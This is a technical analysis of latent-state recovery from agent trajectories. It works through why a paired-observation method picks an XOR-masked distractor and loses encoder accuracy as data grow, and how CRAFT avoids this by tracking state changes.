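The remaining picks must therefore be worse than random, and shared noise can explain why. A copy with 98% encoder accuracy matches the state in 98% of episodes or is its opposite in 98%. If the state happens to be equally common in both agents' trajectories, the close copy will be too, so it seldom differs much between the agents by luck unless the state also does. Poor copies vary more independently of one another, so each has a more separate chance of a large difference by luck. The noise in a copy with encoder accuracy c has a correlation of size 2c − 1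 with the noise in the state. Treating the noise as normally distributed gives an average of roughly 65% for picks made by luck alone.

Combining this figure with the early successes gives averages of about 67%, 68% and 69% for the three dataset sizes. The reported scores of 67.8%, 68.7% and 69.7% are within about a percentage point of these. The estimate also accounts for the slow rise in the scores, because each increase in data lets the method find the state at about one more step. Luck may have contributed to the rise, since twenty seeds with 29 picks each would leave a standard error of about 0.6 points in each average even if all the picks were independent.

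These figures assume that the switching probabilities can take any value from 0 to 1. In their 2024 tests, Levine and colleagues kept every transition probability at 0.1 or above, but the 2025 paper mentions no such limit. The limit would keep switching probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 and lower a random copy's average from 69% to about 64%, because it rules out chains that spend almost all their time at one value. The results in the table fit better without the limit.

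With 500 trajectories, the paired method scores 87.4%, about 18 points better than a blind pick, so it has clearly learned something useful. It can detect whether the state repeats, a difference between the agents that does not fade as the episode goes on. With 5,000 trajectories, its advantage over a blind pick shrinks to 13 points, even though the agents are then easier to tell apart.

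## Why can a pair of observations identify the agent without revealing the state?

A pair of observations, unlike a single one, can show whether the state changed between them. In the test environment, agent A changes state half the time and agent B a quarter of the time, and this difference lasts until the end of the episode. The constant-mask distractor changes exactly when the state does, so two of its values identify the agent almost exactly as well as two states do, although its encoder accuracy is only 50%.

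### What the change bit is worth

The change bit, s_h XOR s_{h+1}, is 1 if the next state differs from the current one and 0 otherwise. It is 1 with probability 1/2 for agent A and 1/4 for agent B, whichever state the agent is in.

Suppose an observer sees only the change bit, and each agent has recorded the same number of episodes. The best rule is to guess A if the state changed and B if it stayed the same. This rule is right for half of A's episodes and three quarters of B's, so its overall accuracy is 62.5%.

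The mutual information follows from the four combinations of agent and change bit:

- A and changed: 25%
- A and stayed: 25%
- B and changed: 12.5%
- B and stayed: 37.5%

Putting these into the formula for mutual information gives about 0.049 bits. This is small, but at step 10 it is about 70,000 times the information in a single observation, and it is no smaller at step 29. With 500 trajectories per agent, the 25-percentage-point gap between the two rates of change is more than eight standard deviations.

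Two successive states give the current state and the change bit. Agent B is equally likely to leave state 0 and state 1, so for either agent the current state and the change bit are independent. The current state therefore helps identify the agent only because the agents' probabilities of being in state 0 differ by 2^(−h), and this difference soon becomes close to zero. Late in an episode, almost all the information that two successive states give about the agent is in the change bit.

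### The distractor has the same change bit

The constant-mask distractor is d_h = s_h XOR e, where e is the random bit that stays fixed for the whole episode. The XOR of two successive values is

d_h XOR d_{h+1} = (s_h XOR e) XOR (s_{h+1} XOR e) = s_h XOR s_{h+1}

The two copies of e cancel because any bit XOR itself is 0. The distractor's change bit therefore equals the state's change bit in every episode and at every step.

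The same cancellation is a known security flaw in cryptography. A one-time pad hides a message by XORing each of its bits with a secret random bit, and it is unbreakable if each secret bit is used only once. If someone reuses a secret bit, an eavesdropper can XOR the two encrypted bits, which removes the secret and shows whether the original bits were equal. The distractor's mask is such a secret bit, and the environment uses it 30 times.

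A single value of the distractor still gives no information about the state, because e is 0 in half of the episodes and 1 in the other half.

A whole episode would reveal the state, because every episode starts in state 0. The distractor's first value is therefore e, and XORing it with any later value gives the state at that step. But an encoder has to represent each observation by itself, and the third robot in the office building would need to determine its location from the current image alone.

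The distractor helps predict the agent only if the pair uses it at both steps. If the paired method combined the true state at one step with the distractor at the next, their XOR would be the change bit masked by e, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 for either agent. The mask also has to stay the same across both steps. If it switches between them with probability q, then late in an episode A's apparent rate of change stays at 50%, while B's rises from 25% to 25% + q/2. The gap shrinks to (1 − 2q)/4, so a mask that switches 10% of the time reduces the best prediction accuracy from 62.5% to 60%.

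### Comparing the two pairs

The parameters that Levine and colleagues give make it possible to calculate how close the distractor pair comes to the true pair.

At step 3, agent B is in state 0 with probability 5/8. It then stays there with probability 3/4, so it is in state 0 at both step 3 and step 4 in 15/32 (46.9%) of its episodes. The other three combinations follow in the same way. For the distractor, the mask swaps 0–0 with 1–1 and 0–1 with 1–0 in half of the episodes, so the two combinations in each swap both get the average of their probabilities. Agent A produces all four combinations equally often in both pairs.

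| Values at the two steps | Agent A, either pair | Agent B, true pair, step 3 | Agent B, true pair, step 10 | Agent B, distractor pair, any step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 25% | 46.9% | 37.6% | 37.5% |
| 0, then 1 | 25% | 15.6% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1, then 0 | 25% | 9.4% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 1, then 1 | 25% | 28.1% | 37.4% | 37.5% |

By step 10, the true pair and the distractor pair have almost the same probabilities. At step 3 the probabilities still differ visibly, but the best guess for each combination of values is already the same for both pairs. It is B when the two values match and A when they differ. An observer with the true pair therefore does best by using only the change bit, which gives a prediction accuracy of 62.5% for both pairs.

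This holds from step 3 onwards. At step 2, agent B is in state 1 twice in a row in 18.75% of its episodes, less often than A, so the best guess for 1–1 is A. At that step, the true pair reaches 65.6%, while the distractor pair stays at 62.5%.

The two change bits are identical in every episode, so the rule "guess B if the values match" gives the same guess from the distractor as from the state. Its two scores are therefore equal on any dataset, however large, and not just on average.

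### The remaining lead in mutual information

Prediction accuracy measures only how often guesses are right, whereas mutual information also reflects how confident each guess can be. At step 3, for instance, 0–0 is stronger evidence for B than 1–1 is. The true pair therefore has slightly higher mutual information.

The information each pair gives about the agent is the change bit's contribution, about 0.0488 bits, plus any information the first value adds once the change bit is known. In the distractor pair, the first value adds none, because it is a fair coin toss for both agents whether or not the state then changes.

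In the true pair, the first value is the current state, which is 0 slightly more often for agent B. If the observer already thinks that the agent is B with probability w, a bit whose probabilities differ by a small gap g between the agents adds approximately

(2/ln 2) × w(1 − w) × g²

bits. Here g is 2^(−h). The state stays the same in 5/8 of all cases, after which w is 3/5, and changes in 3/8 of them, after which w is 1/3. The average of w(1 − w) is therefore

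5/8 × 6/25 + 3/8 × 2/9 = 7/30

and the true pair's lead is

(2/ln 2) × 7/30 × 4^(−h) ≈ 0.67 × 4^(−h) bits

The approximation is already close at step 3, where it gives 0.0105 bits and the exact lead is 0.0107.

| First step of the pair | Best accuracy, true pair | Best accuracy, distractor pair | Lead of the true pair in mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0 |
| 2 | 65.6% | 62.5% | 0.046 bits |
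| 3 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.011 bits |
| 5 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.00066 bits |
| 10 | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.00000064 bits |
| 20 | 62.5% | 62.5% | about 6 × 10^(−13) bits |

The lead is zero at step 1 because both agents start every episode in state 0. Only the change can then distinguish them.

The paired method ranks pairs by mutual information, so with unlimited data it would choose the true pair at every step after the first. But the true pair's margin is below a millionth of a bit by step 10 and shrinks by a factor of four with each further step. The single-observation method fails because it relies on the same weakening clue. The second observation adds the change bit, which the distractor also has, but doesn't strengthen the clue that the distractor lacks.

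### The symmetry behind the tie

If the state labels 0 and 1 were swapped throughout an episode, agent A would still appear to choose at random, and agent B would still stay in the same state three quarters of the time. Apart from its starting state, the swapped episode would look like an ordinary one. The distractor makes this swap in a random half of the episodes, and neither agent's behaviour reveals which episodes were swapped.

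The tie occurs because each agent behaves the same way in both states, not because the two agents are too alike. They behave differently from each other in both states, as CRAFT requires.

*Properties from Mechanisms* (Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio, 2021) gives the general theory. A learner that knows the rules by which hidden states change can recover those states from observations only up to transformations that commute with the rules, meaning that applying the transformation before a step gives the same result as applying it after. In a video of bouncing balls, for example, the laws of motion are the same in metres as in inches, so the learner cannot determine the unit from the video. If several rules operate, only the transformations that commute with all of them remain, so hidden states are easier to recover in environments with more varied rules.

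In the test environment, swapping the two states commutes with both agents' behaviour. An encoder that made this swap in every episode would do no harm, because the names of the codes don't matter. But the observation also contains e, so an encoder can swap the states when e is 1 and leave the state unchanged when e is 0. Because e never changes within an episode, this conditional swap also commutes with both agents' behaviour. The result is the distractor, which can't be repaired by renaming its codes. The theorem assumes that the rules are known, which makes the learner's task easier than it is for the paired method, but the symmetry would remain even then.

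*Beyond ICA* (Wu, 2026) uses the same idea to prove when a different family of models can be recovered from data. Under the proof's conditions, no symmetry is left, so two models that fit the data equally well must agree up to a simple change of coordinates.

An experiment with handwritten digits shows the difference between harmless and harmful swaps more clearly. In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) trained a program on pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. The only label was the XOR of the two digits, which is 1 if they differ. All 20 training runs learned to predict the label, but 11 of them read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0. Those 11 runs counted as failures because the program was supposed to name the digits correctly. All 20 would score 100% on the encoder accuracy measure used for the latent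 state. The constant-mask distractor is worse than the swapped digits because its swap varies from one episode to the next.

### Breaking the symmetry

If symmetry is the cause, an agent that treats the two states differently should break the tie. Suppose we keep agent A but replace B with an agent C that chooses state 0 with probability 3/4 at every step, whatever the current state. From step 2 onwards, C's choices at two successive steps are independent, so it is in state 0 at both with probability 3/4 × 3/4 = 56.25%.

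| Values at the two steps | Agent A, either pair | Agent C, true pair | Agent C, distractor pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, then 0 | 25% | 56.25% | 31.25% |
| 0, then 1 | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 1, then 0 | 25% | 18.75% | 18.75% |
| 1, then 1 | 25% | 6.25% | 31.25% |

With the true pair, an observer should guess C only for 0–0. This is right for 56.25% of C's episodes and 75% of A's, so prediction accuracy is 65.6%. With the distractor, the observer can't tell 0–0, which points to C, from 1–1, which points strongly to A. The observer can use only the fact that C changes state slightly less often than A, in 37.5% of cases instead of 50%, so prediction accuracy falls to 56.3%. The mutual information is 0.094 bits for the true pair and 0.011 bits for the distractor. The true pair's advantage on both measures doesn't shrink as the episode goes on, so a method that uses pairs could now find the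 true state with a moderate amount of data.

A slight asymmetry separates the true pair from the distractor pair in mutual information but not in prediction accuracy. Suppose that agent B stays in state 0 with probability 80% and in state 1 with probability 70%. Late in an episode, both pairs then have a best prediction accuracy of 63%, because the best guess is still B when the values match and A when they differ. But the true pair has about 0.061 bits of mutual information and the distractor pair 0.053, and this difference is permanent. Accuracy separates the pairs only if the asymmetry is strong enough to change the best guess for at least one combination of values.

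In other matching problems, too, changing what the data contain can help when adding more of the same kind of data does not. In *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (Xu and Kanan, 2026), the task is to match one system's colours to another's, using only the similarity between each pair of colours within each system. If the colours are nine evenly spaced hues on a colour wheel, turning the wheel by one place leaves all the similarities unchanged, so the matching can be wrong for every colour and still fit perfectly. Giving the program 64 times as many attempts reduced its average error only from 0.638 to 0.623. Adding more evenly spaced hues doesn't remove the problem either. But when Xu and Kanan replaced the nine hues with nine colours chosen to avoid the symmetry, the share of severe failures across 93 representations from vision models fell from 75% to 2%.

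Fixing some of the names can also break a symmetry. Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, consider a program that must give the labels 0, 1, 2 and 3 to four kinds of image. It knows only that the first and last labels add up to 3, and so do the middle two. Eight ways of assigning the labels satisfy both conditions. If the program also knows that the second label is 1, only two remain. (The paper gives four, which is correct only if two kinds of image may share a label.)

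In the test environment, every episode begins in state 0, which provides this kind of information. B's random choices gradually erase the influence of the start, leaving the true pair with a small lead in mutual information. A method that looks at two steps in isolation cannot trace the state back to the start.

### Why held-out data cannot expose the distractor

Researchers usually test a trained predictor on held-out data, recordings it did not see during training. This exposes overfitting but not reliance on the distractor, because the distractor also predicts the agent in new episodes from A and B. If the owner of the two robots held back half of her videos as a test, the result would give her no reason to doubt the encoder.

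*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) describes the same difficulty in programs that combine neural networks with logical rules. In one example, a self-driving car must stop for pedestrians and for red lights. If its network confuses the two, the car still stops whenever it should, even if the training data include every combination of lights and pedestrians. The mistake matters once the network is used with a different rule, such as one that lets an ambulance pass red lights in an emergency. The ambulance would then drive on when there are pedestrians in the road.

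The distractor is similarly harmless when used only to tell A from B. A third robot that used the distractor to infer which wing of the building it was in would be wrong in half of its runs, and at every step of those runs.

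## Why does the chosen encoder get worse as the data grow?

The paired method's encoder accuracy fell from 87.4% with 500 trajectories per agent to 86.1% with 1,000 and 82.1% with 5,000. Levine and colleagues offer a likely reason: the method picks the constant-mask distractor more often when it has more data. They do not report how often it did so, but they describe their parameters in enough detail to check the explanation by calculation. The calculation supports it, though the effect is indirect. More data eliminates the other candidates without making the distractor look better than the state, and most of the candidates eliminated late are good encoders.

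The reported averages already support this. Each time the method picks the distractor, it loses 50 points of encoder accuracy. With 500 trajectories, the distractor can therefore account for at most about 25% of the picks, even if all the others were perfect. With 5,000, it must account for about 36% unless the other picks were also poor, but the calculation below suggests they were nearly perfect.

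The five-point fall from 500 to 5,000 is also larger than chance would usually produce, but the 1.3-point difference between 500 and 1,000 could easily be noise. If each late pick is a coin toss between an encoder that scores 100% and one that scores 50%, the average over 20 runs of 29 pairs each has a standard error of about one point, or somewhat more because neighbouring pairs share data.

### Most serious rivals are close copies of the state

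Besides the state and the distractor, the observation contains 126 random copies, each of which is the state XOR a randomly drawn exogenous chain. Let q be the probability that a copy's exogenous bit flips between one step and the next. Flips weaken the evidence about the agent, as they do for a mask that sometimes switches. Late in an episode, two successive values of the copy allow a prediction accuracy of

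0.5 + |1 − 2q|/8

The state and the distractor both have q = 0 and reach 62.5%. A copy with q = 50% is useless at 50%.

If an exogenous bit switches from 0 to 1 with probability 2.5% and back with probability 97.5%, it flips on about 5% of steps, and the copy's prediction accuracy is 61.25%, just short of the best. The copy's encoder accuracy is 97.5% because the bit is almost always 0, so a method that picks this copy by mistake loses very little accuracy.

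Most copies with a small q are like this one. An exogenous bit can flip rarely because it spends nearly all its time at one value, which requires only one small switching probability, or because it stays at each value for a long time, which requires both switching probabilities to be small. The second kind makes a bad encoder, and the distractor is its extreme case, with both probabilities equal to zero. When the probabilities are drawn at random, both are below 1% for only one chain in 10,000, and the environment has 126 chains.

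### How quickly more data rules them out

To compare a copy with the state, apply the same rule to both, "guess B if the two values match". The two guesses differ only in episodes where the exogenous bit flips, which is about qm of the m episodes from each agent. In agent A's disputed episodes, the state and the copy are each right half the time. In agent B's, the state is right three quarters of the time and the copy one quarter. The state therefore gains an average lead of qm/2 correct guesses. Each of the 2qm disputed episodes moves the lead up or down by one, so the noise in it is about √(2qm). Dividing the lead by the noise gives

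√(qm/8) standard errors

With 500 trajectories per agent, the copy that flips 5% of the time is 1.8 standard errors behind the state, so it can still win by luck. With 5,000 it is 5.6 standard errors behind and has practically no chance. (The paired method ranks by mutual information instead of correct guesses, but that rules out copies at nearly the same rate.)

With a cut-off of two standard errors, a copy survives when q is below 32/m. The table shows how many of the 126 random copies should survive late in an episode, given switching probabilities drawn uniformly between 0 and 1.

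| | 500 per agent | 1,000 per agent | 5,000 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest q that survives | 6.4% | 3.2% | 0.64% |
| Random copies below it | 8.9 | 4.3 | 0.8 |
| Average encoder accuracy of those copies | 93% | 96% | 99% |

The method can also mix features, for example by taking the state at one step and a close copy at the next. Such a pair survives if the copy disagrees with the state in less than 32/m of episodes. This adds about 17 good pairs with 500 trajectories, eight with 1,000 and fewer than two with 5,000. Pairs of two different close copies add more, but disappear even faster as the data grow.

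One group of the random copies is harmful. In these copies, the exogenous bit flips at almost every step, so the copy changes when the state doesn't, and vice versa. This pattern identifies the agent just as well, but the bit spends about half its time at each value, so the copy's encoder accuracy is close to 50%. About one such copy should survive with 500 trajectories, and with 1,000, roughly one environment in four should have one. Losing these copies improves the encoder, but there are too few of them to offset the loss of the good ones.

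### A coin toss between the best encoder and the worst

More data can't rule out the distractor in this way, because its q is exactly zero, so no episode provides evidence against it. Once the close copies are ruled out, the only choice left in the late steps is between the state and the distractor.

Only the true pair's slight advantage in mutual information could settle this choice. As calculated earlier, this advantage is about 0.67 × 4^(−h) bits for the pair that starts at step h. In a dataset of m trajectories, however, the first value in either pair appears to add about 0.72/m bits on average by chance. With 5,000 trajectories, that is 0.00014 bits. The true pair's advantage is almost five times this amount at step 5, but less than a third of it at step 7.

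With the usual large-sample approximation for this noise, the probability that the distractor pair measures higher than the true pair is

½ × exp(−(7/15) × m/4^h)

For 5,000 trajectories this gives almost zero up to step 4, then 5% at step 5, 28% at step 6, 43% at step 7 and close to 50% from there to the end of the episode. Encoder accuracy at the late steps is then (100% + 50%)/2 = 75%. Including the early steps, where the true pair wins, raises the average to about 79%. (This leaves out the pair that starts at step 1, where the state is always 0. There, any varying bit can seem to add information by luck, and the state can't.)

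The reported figure is 82.1%. The calculation should give too low a figure because it allows only two candidates, whereas with 5,000 trajectories a close copy is still chosen occasionally and is almost as good as the state. The comparison across dataset sizes is more informative.

| | 500 per agent | 1,000 per agent | 5,000 per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculated, if only the state and the distractor compete | 78% | 78% | 79% |
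| Reported | 87.4% | 86.1% | 82.1% |

With only two candidates, encoder accuracy would rise slightly as the data grew, because the true pair would win at one or two more steps. The other candidates must therefore cause the decline. They raise the reported score more than nine points above the two-candidate figure with 500 trajectories, but only three points with 5,000.

The calculation supports Levine and colleagues' explanation, and it also shows how much the result depends on the constant-mask distractor they designed. Without that distractor, the same elimination would leave the state as the only strong candidate at the late steps, and the paired method should improve with more data.

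### When the true state would win again

The formula also shows how much data would reverse the decline. The distractor's chance of winning falls from 50% to 18% when m reaches about 2 × 4^h. That is about 2,200 trajectories per agent for step 5, 2.2 million for step 10, and 2.4 trillion for step 20.

As the data grow, the score should therefore rise, fall, and then rise again. With a few dozen trajectories, even a useless copy with q = 50% is less than two standard errors behind the state, so the method picks almost at random and should score near the 69% of a random copy. More data then removes the worst candidates, and the score climbs. Somewhere in the hundreds of trajectories, the close copies start to drop out, and the score falls to a low of around 80%. After that it rises again, but each fourfold increase in data secures only about one more step and adds less than one point. An average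 of 90% would take on the order of a hundred billion trajectories per agent. The decline therefore occurs at dataset sizes that someone could collect, but not in the limit of infinite data.

A method that selected by prediction accuracy wouldn't recover even in that limit, because the two pairs are equally accurate from step 3 onwards. The choice between them would depend on something irrelevant, such as which feature comes first in the list.

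### When more data does harm

More data makes the chosen encoder worse when the features that survive stricter selection on the training task do worse on the real task than the features that selection removes. As the data grow from a few dozen trajectories to a few hundred, selection removes mostly poor copies, so the encoder improves. From 500 to 5,000 trajectories, the encoder gets worse because selection removes copies with an average encoder accuracy of over 90% and leaves two that average 75%.

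This condition can hold even while the learner improves at its training task. The features that the paired method picks get steadily better at identifying the agent as the data grow, going from 61% accuracy to 62.5%. If the owner of the two robots plotted prediction accuracy on new videos against the number of training videos, she would see an ordinary curve that rises and levels off.

The decline differs from overfitting, which more data usually reduces. More data reduces overfitting here too. When the method picks a close copy of the state over the state itself with 500 trajectories, it is overfitting mildly, since the copy's apparent advantage would disappear on new episodes. With more data, the method stops picking these copies, which happen to be good encoders, but it can still pick the distractor, whose advantage is not due to chance.

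The decline also differs from "peaking", the best-known case in which more data makes a learner worse. Loog and Viering (2022) describe peaking in *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior*, and researchers now often call it sample-wise double descent. As the training set grows, the error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again. The cause seems to be instability, which is greatest when the number of examples is close to the learner's capacity. One well-studied linear classifier peaks when the number of examples equals the number of input features, because it must then estimate many small quantities and divide by them. The paired method ranks a fixed list of 16,384 pairs without estimating any such quantities, and its decline occurs well beyond 128 examples, the number of bits in an observation.

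A closer parallel is "dipping", in which performance gets worse beyond some dataset size and never recovers. Loog and Viering say that this requires a learner that optimises something other than the measure used to judge it, and a set of candidate solutions that doesn't contain the right one. In an experiment they mention, the label was the parity of all the binary features, and a decision-tree learner's test error rose with more training data, apparently because the learner chose one feature at a time. The paired method meets the first requirement but not the second, because the true encoder is among its candidates. It gets worse instead because a wrong encoder scores almost as well as the true one.

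Such curves also occur outside constructed examples. Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, measured learning curves for 28 learning methods on 265 tabular datasets and found that about 14% were significantly ill-behaved, a figure that includes curves that improve in sudden jumps as well as curves that get worse. The share ranged from 1.5% for decision trees to 58.1% for one type of support vector machine. But these curves all measure performance on the task the learner was trained on, so a similar count would miss the paired method's decline, which appears only when someone compares the encoder with the true state.

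### Underspecification and ordinary spurious correlation

The near-tie between the state and the distractor is an example of underspecification, as described in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it could return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. It returns one of them arbitrarily, and they may behave very differently in use.

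D'Amour and colleagues contrast this with what they call structural failure, which covers ordinary spurious correlation. In one of their examples, a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The marks contained information about the diagnosis that was not in the rest of the image, so the best possible predictor on the training data had to use them. In such cases, more data of the same kind only strengthens the learner's reliance on the wrong feature. If the distractor were an ordinary spurious feature, it would predict better than the state, and encoder accuracy at the late steps would tend to 50% instead of 75%.

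The two explanations also predict different patterns across repeated runs. Under structural failure, all runs should make the same mistake. Under underspecification, the mistake should vary with arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which is how D'Amour and colleagues detected it in large image and language models. If underspecification explains the result in the test by Levine and colleagues, about half of the 20 runs with 5,000 trajectories should have found the true state at any given late step, and most of the others should have found the distractor. The paper reports only averages, so checking this would take one short rerun.

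Large neural networks are often underspecified because they have more adjustable parameters than training examples, so extra data can at least rule out some candidates. Geirhos and colleagues doubted that it would rule out enough, noting that opportunities for shortcuts do not disappear when a dataset grows by some orders of magnitude. In the test environment, extra data reduces the candidates from dozens to two and then, at the late steps, is of almost no further help.

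### What recent theory says about more data

Three recent papers prove results about when adding data stops a learner from relying on a spurious feature. They use different models, but in each of them the answer depends on whether the data contain cases that distinguish the spurious feature from the right one.

*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (Bombari and Mondelli, 2025) gives the most favourable result. Its inputs have two parts, such as a boat and its blue background, and the label depends only on the first part plus noise. The paper measures reliance on the background by replacing the boat with an unrelated object and checking whether the prediction still follows the original label. Ordinary linear regression, with no penalty on large weights, shows no reliance on the background on average. With far more examples than input dimensions, it also shows almost none on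 any particular dataset.

A penalty on large weights brings back the reliance on the background, and such a penalty can be present even if no one added it. Bombari and Mondelli prove that a very wide network with a fixed random first layer behaves like linear regression with a built-in penalty, part of which shrinks in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of examples. In this model, more data therefore reduces the penalty, which eventually reduces reliance on the background.

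Their proofs for regression assume that the covariance matrix of the inputs is invertible. This means that no part of the input may be an exact linear function of the rest, so some boats must appear without the usual background. The two change bits in the test environment violate this assumption because they are equal in every episode. A regression that used them to predict the agent could divide the weight between them in any proportion without changing its predictions.

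*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies training when the cases that separate the shortcut from the true feature are rare. The label is the XOR of two input bits, and a third bit agrees with the label in all but a small share λ of examples. A two-layer network trains on new examples throughout, so longer training also means more data. If λ shrinks towards zero fast enough as the number of input bits grows, the network learns the third bit first and exponentially fast. The large third-bit feature then suppresses the growth of the XOR feature. After a number of examples that, to within a small factor, would be enough to learn the XOR without the shortcut, the network is right on almost all examples where the third bit agrees with the label and wrong on almost all the others.

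If λ stays fixed, the exceptions keep producing errors, and these eventually allow the XOR feature to grow. In simulations with 100 input bits, the network began to learn it after about 500 batches of 5,000 examples, though it never fully discarded the shortcut. LaBonte and Muthukumar have no complete proof for this case, but they derive a growth rate for the XOR feature in a simplified version with a single neuron:

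2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ)

This is 0.40 when 10% of the examples are exceptions, 0.09 when 1% are, 0.014 when 0.1% are, and zero at λ = 0. The distractor corresponds to λ = 0, since its change bit always matches the state's. The comparison is limited because their network is biased toward the third bit partly because that bit is simpler than an XOR, while the paired method has no bias toward simple features.

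The closest match to the recovery estimate comes from Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?*. They consider data from several environments, such as different hospitals, in which the relation between the right features and the label stays the same while the relation between the spurious features and the label may vary. A number γ measures how much it varies. If it doesn't vary at all, no amount of data can identify the right features. If it does, the critical number of examples per environment is proportional to

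k(d − k)/(|E|γ²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, k the number that are right and |E| the number of environments. With less than half this number, every method has a substantial error in the worst case. With more than twice as many, some method's error shrinks steadily as the data grow.

The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, a label that depends linearly on the right features, and environments that differ in enough directions to expose every spurious one. The example with a row of bits and two agents meets none of these assumptions, but the data required follows the same square law. Halving γ in the theorem quadruples the data required, and so does each further step of an episode in the example, because it halves the difference between the agents' state probabilities. That difference is 2^(−h) at step h, and the inverse of its square is the 4^h in the recovery estimate.

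Zhou and colleagues also tested the two remedies separately on artificial data. Raising γ from 0.1 to 0.6 increased the share of right features among those selected from 20%, the level expected from random selection, to 100%. In a separate test, ten times as much data raised the share from 70% to 100%. They advise people whose environments differ little to look for more varied environments before collecting more data from similar ones. For the owner of the two robots, a few weeks of video from a robot that strongly prefers one wing would therefore help more than years of additional video from a pair that differ only in how often they switch wings.

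## How can the same prediction be used to recover the true state?

CRAFT also predicts the agent from pairs of observations, and its predictor can pick the constant-mask distractor just as the paired method does. This does no harm because CRAFT keeps only the predictor's output, rather than using its features as the encoder. Late in an episode, that output shows whether the state has changed. Every episode starts in the same state, so CRAFT can work out the state at each later step by following the changes. It then trains a separate encoder to recognise that state from a single observation.

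### From pairs to states

The algorithm of Levine and colleagues has five parts:

1. For each pair of neighbouring steps, CRAFT trains a model on all the recordings. The model takes two successive observations and outputs the log-odds that they came from agent A and not agent B.
2. At step 1, CRAFT puts all the trajectories in one group, because they all start in the same latent state.
3. It sorts the trajectories in each group into clusters according to the model's output for their next pair of observations. Each cluster should contain the trajectories that moved to the same next state.
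4. Clusters from different groups may have reached the same state. CRAFT trains a classifier to tell their new observations apart, and merges two clusters if the classifier fails. The resulting clusters are the groups for the next step, where the sorting starts again.
5. For each step, CRAFT trains an encoder to predict a trajectory's group from a single observation.

The log-odds are ln[P(A | pair) / P(B | pair)], which is zero if both agents are equally likely and positive if A is likelier. With equally many trajectories from each agent and unlimited data, the best model outputs

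ln[(share of A's trajectories that make this transition) / (share of B's that do)]

The exogenous factors drop out of this ratio, so all pairs that show the same transition get the same output.

In the test environment, both agents start in state 0. Agent A stays there in half of its episodes and agent B in three quarters, so the output for staying is ln(0.5/0.75) = ln(2/3), or about −0.41. The output for changing state is ln(0.5/0.25) = ln 2, or about 0.69. The two values differ by ln 3 ≈ 1.10, so CRAFT can separate the trajectories by their state at step 2.

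From step 2 on, there are four possible transitions. The table gives the ideal output for each, calculated from the paper's parameters.

| Transition | From step 1 | From step 2 | From step 3 | Late in the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0 | −0.41 | −0.81 | −0.63 | −0.41 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.69 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 0 | – | 1.39 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| 1 to 1 | – | 0.29 | −0.12 | −0.41 |

At step 2, the transitions 0 to 1 and 1 to 1 both give ln(4/3) ≈ 0.29, because A makes each of them in 1/4 of its episodes and B in 3/16. Their clusters coincide, and only the previous state can separate them. This overlap would be harmless, since both transitions end in state 1. Late in the episode, however, staying in state 0 and staying in state 1 both give −0.41, so someone who saw only the outputs could not tell which state the agent was in.

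CRAFT avoids the problem by comparing outputs only within a group. For trajectories that are all in state s, the output is the sum of two parts:

ln[P_A(s) / P_B(s)] + ln[P_A(next state | s) / P_B(next state | s)]

The first part is the same for every member of a group, so only the second part can distinguish them. The outputs for staying and changing differ by ln 3 in every group and at every step. The agents' visiting rates, which become almost equal as the episode goes on, no longer matter.

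CRAFT merges clusters that show the same state, because otherwise the number of clusters would double at each step and reach about 537 million by step 30. After step 2 there are four clusters, but the two whose trajectories went from 0 to 0 and from 1 to 0 now show the same state with the same mix of exogenous factors. To test whether two clusters match, CRAFT takes its best classifier for telling them apart and sums the fraction of each cluster that it misclassifies. Ideally, the sum is 1 if the clusters are in the same state and 0 if they are in different states. CRAFT merges them if the sum is above 0.5, which leaves room for some wrongly sorted trajectories.

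### Why the distractor does no harm

The predictor in this test uses one bit of each observation. Apart from some rounding of its outputs, minimising its loss means choosing the two bits that together have the most mutual information with the agent's identity. The paired method chooses bits the same way, so with 5,000 trajectories per agent, CRAFT's predictor should also pick the distractor at about half of the late steps. Yet CRAFT's final encoders were almost perfect with this much data, while the paired method's were not.

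The next table follows one episode in which the random mask is 1, so the distractor always shows the opposite of the state.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True state | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Distractor | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Change since the previous step, according to the distractor | – | no | yes | no | yes |
| State inferred from a start in 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

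The distractor has the wrong value at every step, but its changes between steps are correct, so we can use them to recover the true states once we know the starting state.

When CRAFT trains its final encoder on the inferred states, a feature has to match those states directly. The true state bit does so in every episode, while the distractor does so in only half. A few dozen trajectories would be enough to show this difference of 50 percentage points, whereas in agent prediction the two features differ by less than a millionth of a bit at the late steps.

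The known start is needed only to produce the training labels. The trained encoder takes a single observation, so the third robot in the office building could use it from any location.

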